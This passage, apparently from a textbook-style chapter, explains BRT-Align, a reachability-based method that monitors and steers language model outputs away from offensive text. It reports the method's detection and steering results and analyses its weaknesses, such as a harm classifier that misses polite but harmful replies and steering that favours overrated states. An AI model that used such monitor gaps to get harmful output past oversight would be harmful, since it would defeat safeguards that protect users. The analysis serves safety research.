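The path certificate applies only to the waypoints, so covering the straight lines between them requires an extra margin. If the barrier measures distance and the waypoints are 10 centimetres apart, a margin of 5 centimetres is enough. The certificate also does not cover collisions involving parts of the arm other than the hand, or deviations from the planned path. Accounting for those deviations would require a bound on the tracking error, like the one in Knuth and colleagues' planner.

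### Text generation as motion

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text so far, so the process resembles a system moving from state to state. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to this process. Their method, BRT-Align, estimates which internal states of the model lead to harmful text.

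The exact state is the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far and grows with the text. BRT-Align instead uses the model's internal representation of the latest token at its 20th layer, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. It also assumes that the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt leads to only one reply.

The margin comes from a separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, that estimates the probability that a text is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus this probability, so the forbidden region contains every text that is at least 50% likely to be offensive. The value of a state is the lowest margin in the rest of the reply. Karnik and Bansal train a network to predict it in two ways:

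- RL-BRT-Align uses the discounted equation, without the choice of actions, and so takes every later step into account.
- Sample-BRT-Align learns only whether the finished reply is offensive.

A predicted value of zero or less triggers an alarm, and the program can then stop the reply or pass it to a person. BRT-Align can also steer the model without changing its weights. When the value falls below a threshold, it tries small random changes to the model's internal state and applies the one with the highest predicted value.

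### Detection and steering results

Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align on five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They trained the value networks on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and tested them on other BeaverTails prompts and on two datasets not used in training, RealToxicity (about 99,400 prompts) and UltraSafety (3,000 prompts written to elicit harmful replies).

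For Llama2-7b, RL-BRT-Align detected 98.5% of the unsafe replies and passed 75.0% of the safe ones. Sample-BRT-Align detected 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Two earlier methods, SAP and RE-Control, were of little use as monitors because SAP raised an alarm for nearly every reply and RE-Control for almost none. False alarms are still a problem for BRT-Align because most replies are safe. On BeaverTails, about 14% of Llama2-7b's replies counted as unsafe, and at that rate about 61% of RL-BRT-Align's alarms would be false.

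RL-BRT-Align raised its first alarm between the 7th and 12th token on average, depending on the model. The paper concludes that the method anticipates harm 7 to 10 tokens in advance, but those averages give the alarm's position, not the number of tokens between it and the harmful words.

The next table covers prompts that led to unsafe replies without steering. It shows how often each method made the reply safe.

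| Model | SAP | RE-Control | Sample-BRT-Align | RL-BRT-Align |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

RL-BRT-Align did best on every model, but 15 to 46% of the replies were still unsafe. Steering also made replies less relevant to their prompts. In one example, steering Llama2-7b avoided a violent continuation but produced a question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

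The same classifier defined the forbidden region and judged the results, so the table shows how often the classifier accepted the steered replies, not how often a person would consider them harmless.

### What a hard guarantee would need

A hard guarantee for a learned forbidden region would need three things that neither the camera-based filters nor BRT-Align have:

- **A forbidden region that matches real harm.** A polite reply with instructions for making a weapon might not count as offensive. On UltraSafety, the classifier rated 96 to 99.6% of the unsteered replies as safe, although the prompts asked for harmful content. Some of these replies may have been refusals, but the classifier cannot show how many were harmful without being offensive. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) call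 for broader definitions of harm.
- **An encoder that never gives a dangerous situation the same latent state as a safe one.** BRT-Align keeps the representation of one token at one layer, but the next token depends on the whole cache. Two texts could therefore have similar latent states and continue differently.
- **An error bound on the latent dynamics.** It must hold at every state the system can reach, including those that the filter's own corrections produce. BRT-Align's steering picks the change with the highest predicted value, which favours states that the network overrates.

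The 2026 bound by Mootz and colleagues addresses the encoder and the latent dynamics. It takes the true measure of safety as given, so it cannot show that a classifier's forbidden region matches real harm.

A language model's dynamics are known, unlike those of a robot's surroundings, because its weights determine exactly how likely each next token is. If the model always picks the most likely token, a program can generate the whole reply to a given prompt and check it before anyone reads it. This gives the exact safety value for that prompt without a latent state or an error bound. A value network can save time by stopping a bad reply early, but the check is still limited by its definition of harm.

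A guarantee for all prompts is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to test, so a verifier would have to bound the model's behaviour over large groups of prompts at once. Some verifiers could not complete a single proof for the quadrotor network with 275 parameters, and the smallest model in the BRT-Align tests has 1.5 billion.

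Chatbots often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. The standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text is reachable, including every harmful one. A hard guarantee would require a rule that blocks some tokens completely. The user's next message is also an unknown input, like the other pilot in the aircraft example. If the model can run commands or control machines, the effects depend on systems outside its weights, whose dynamics may also be unknown.
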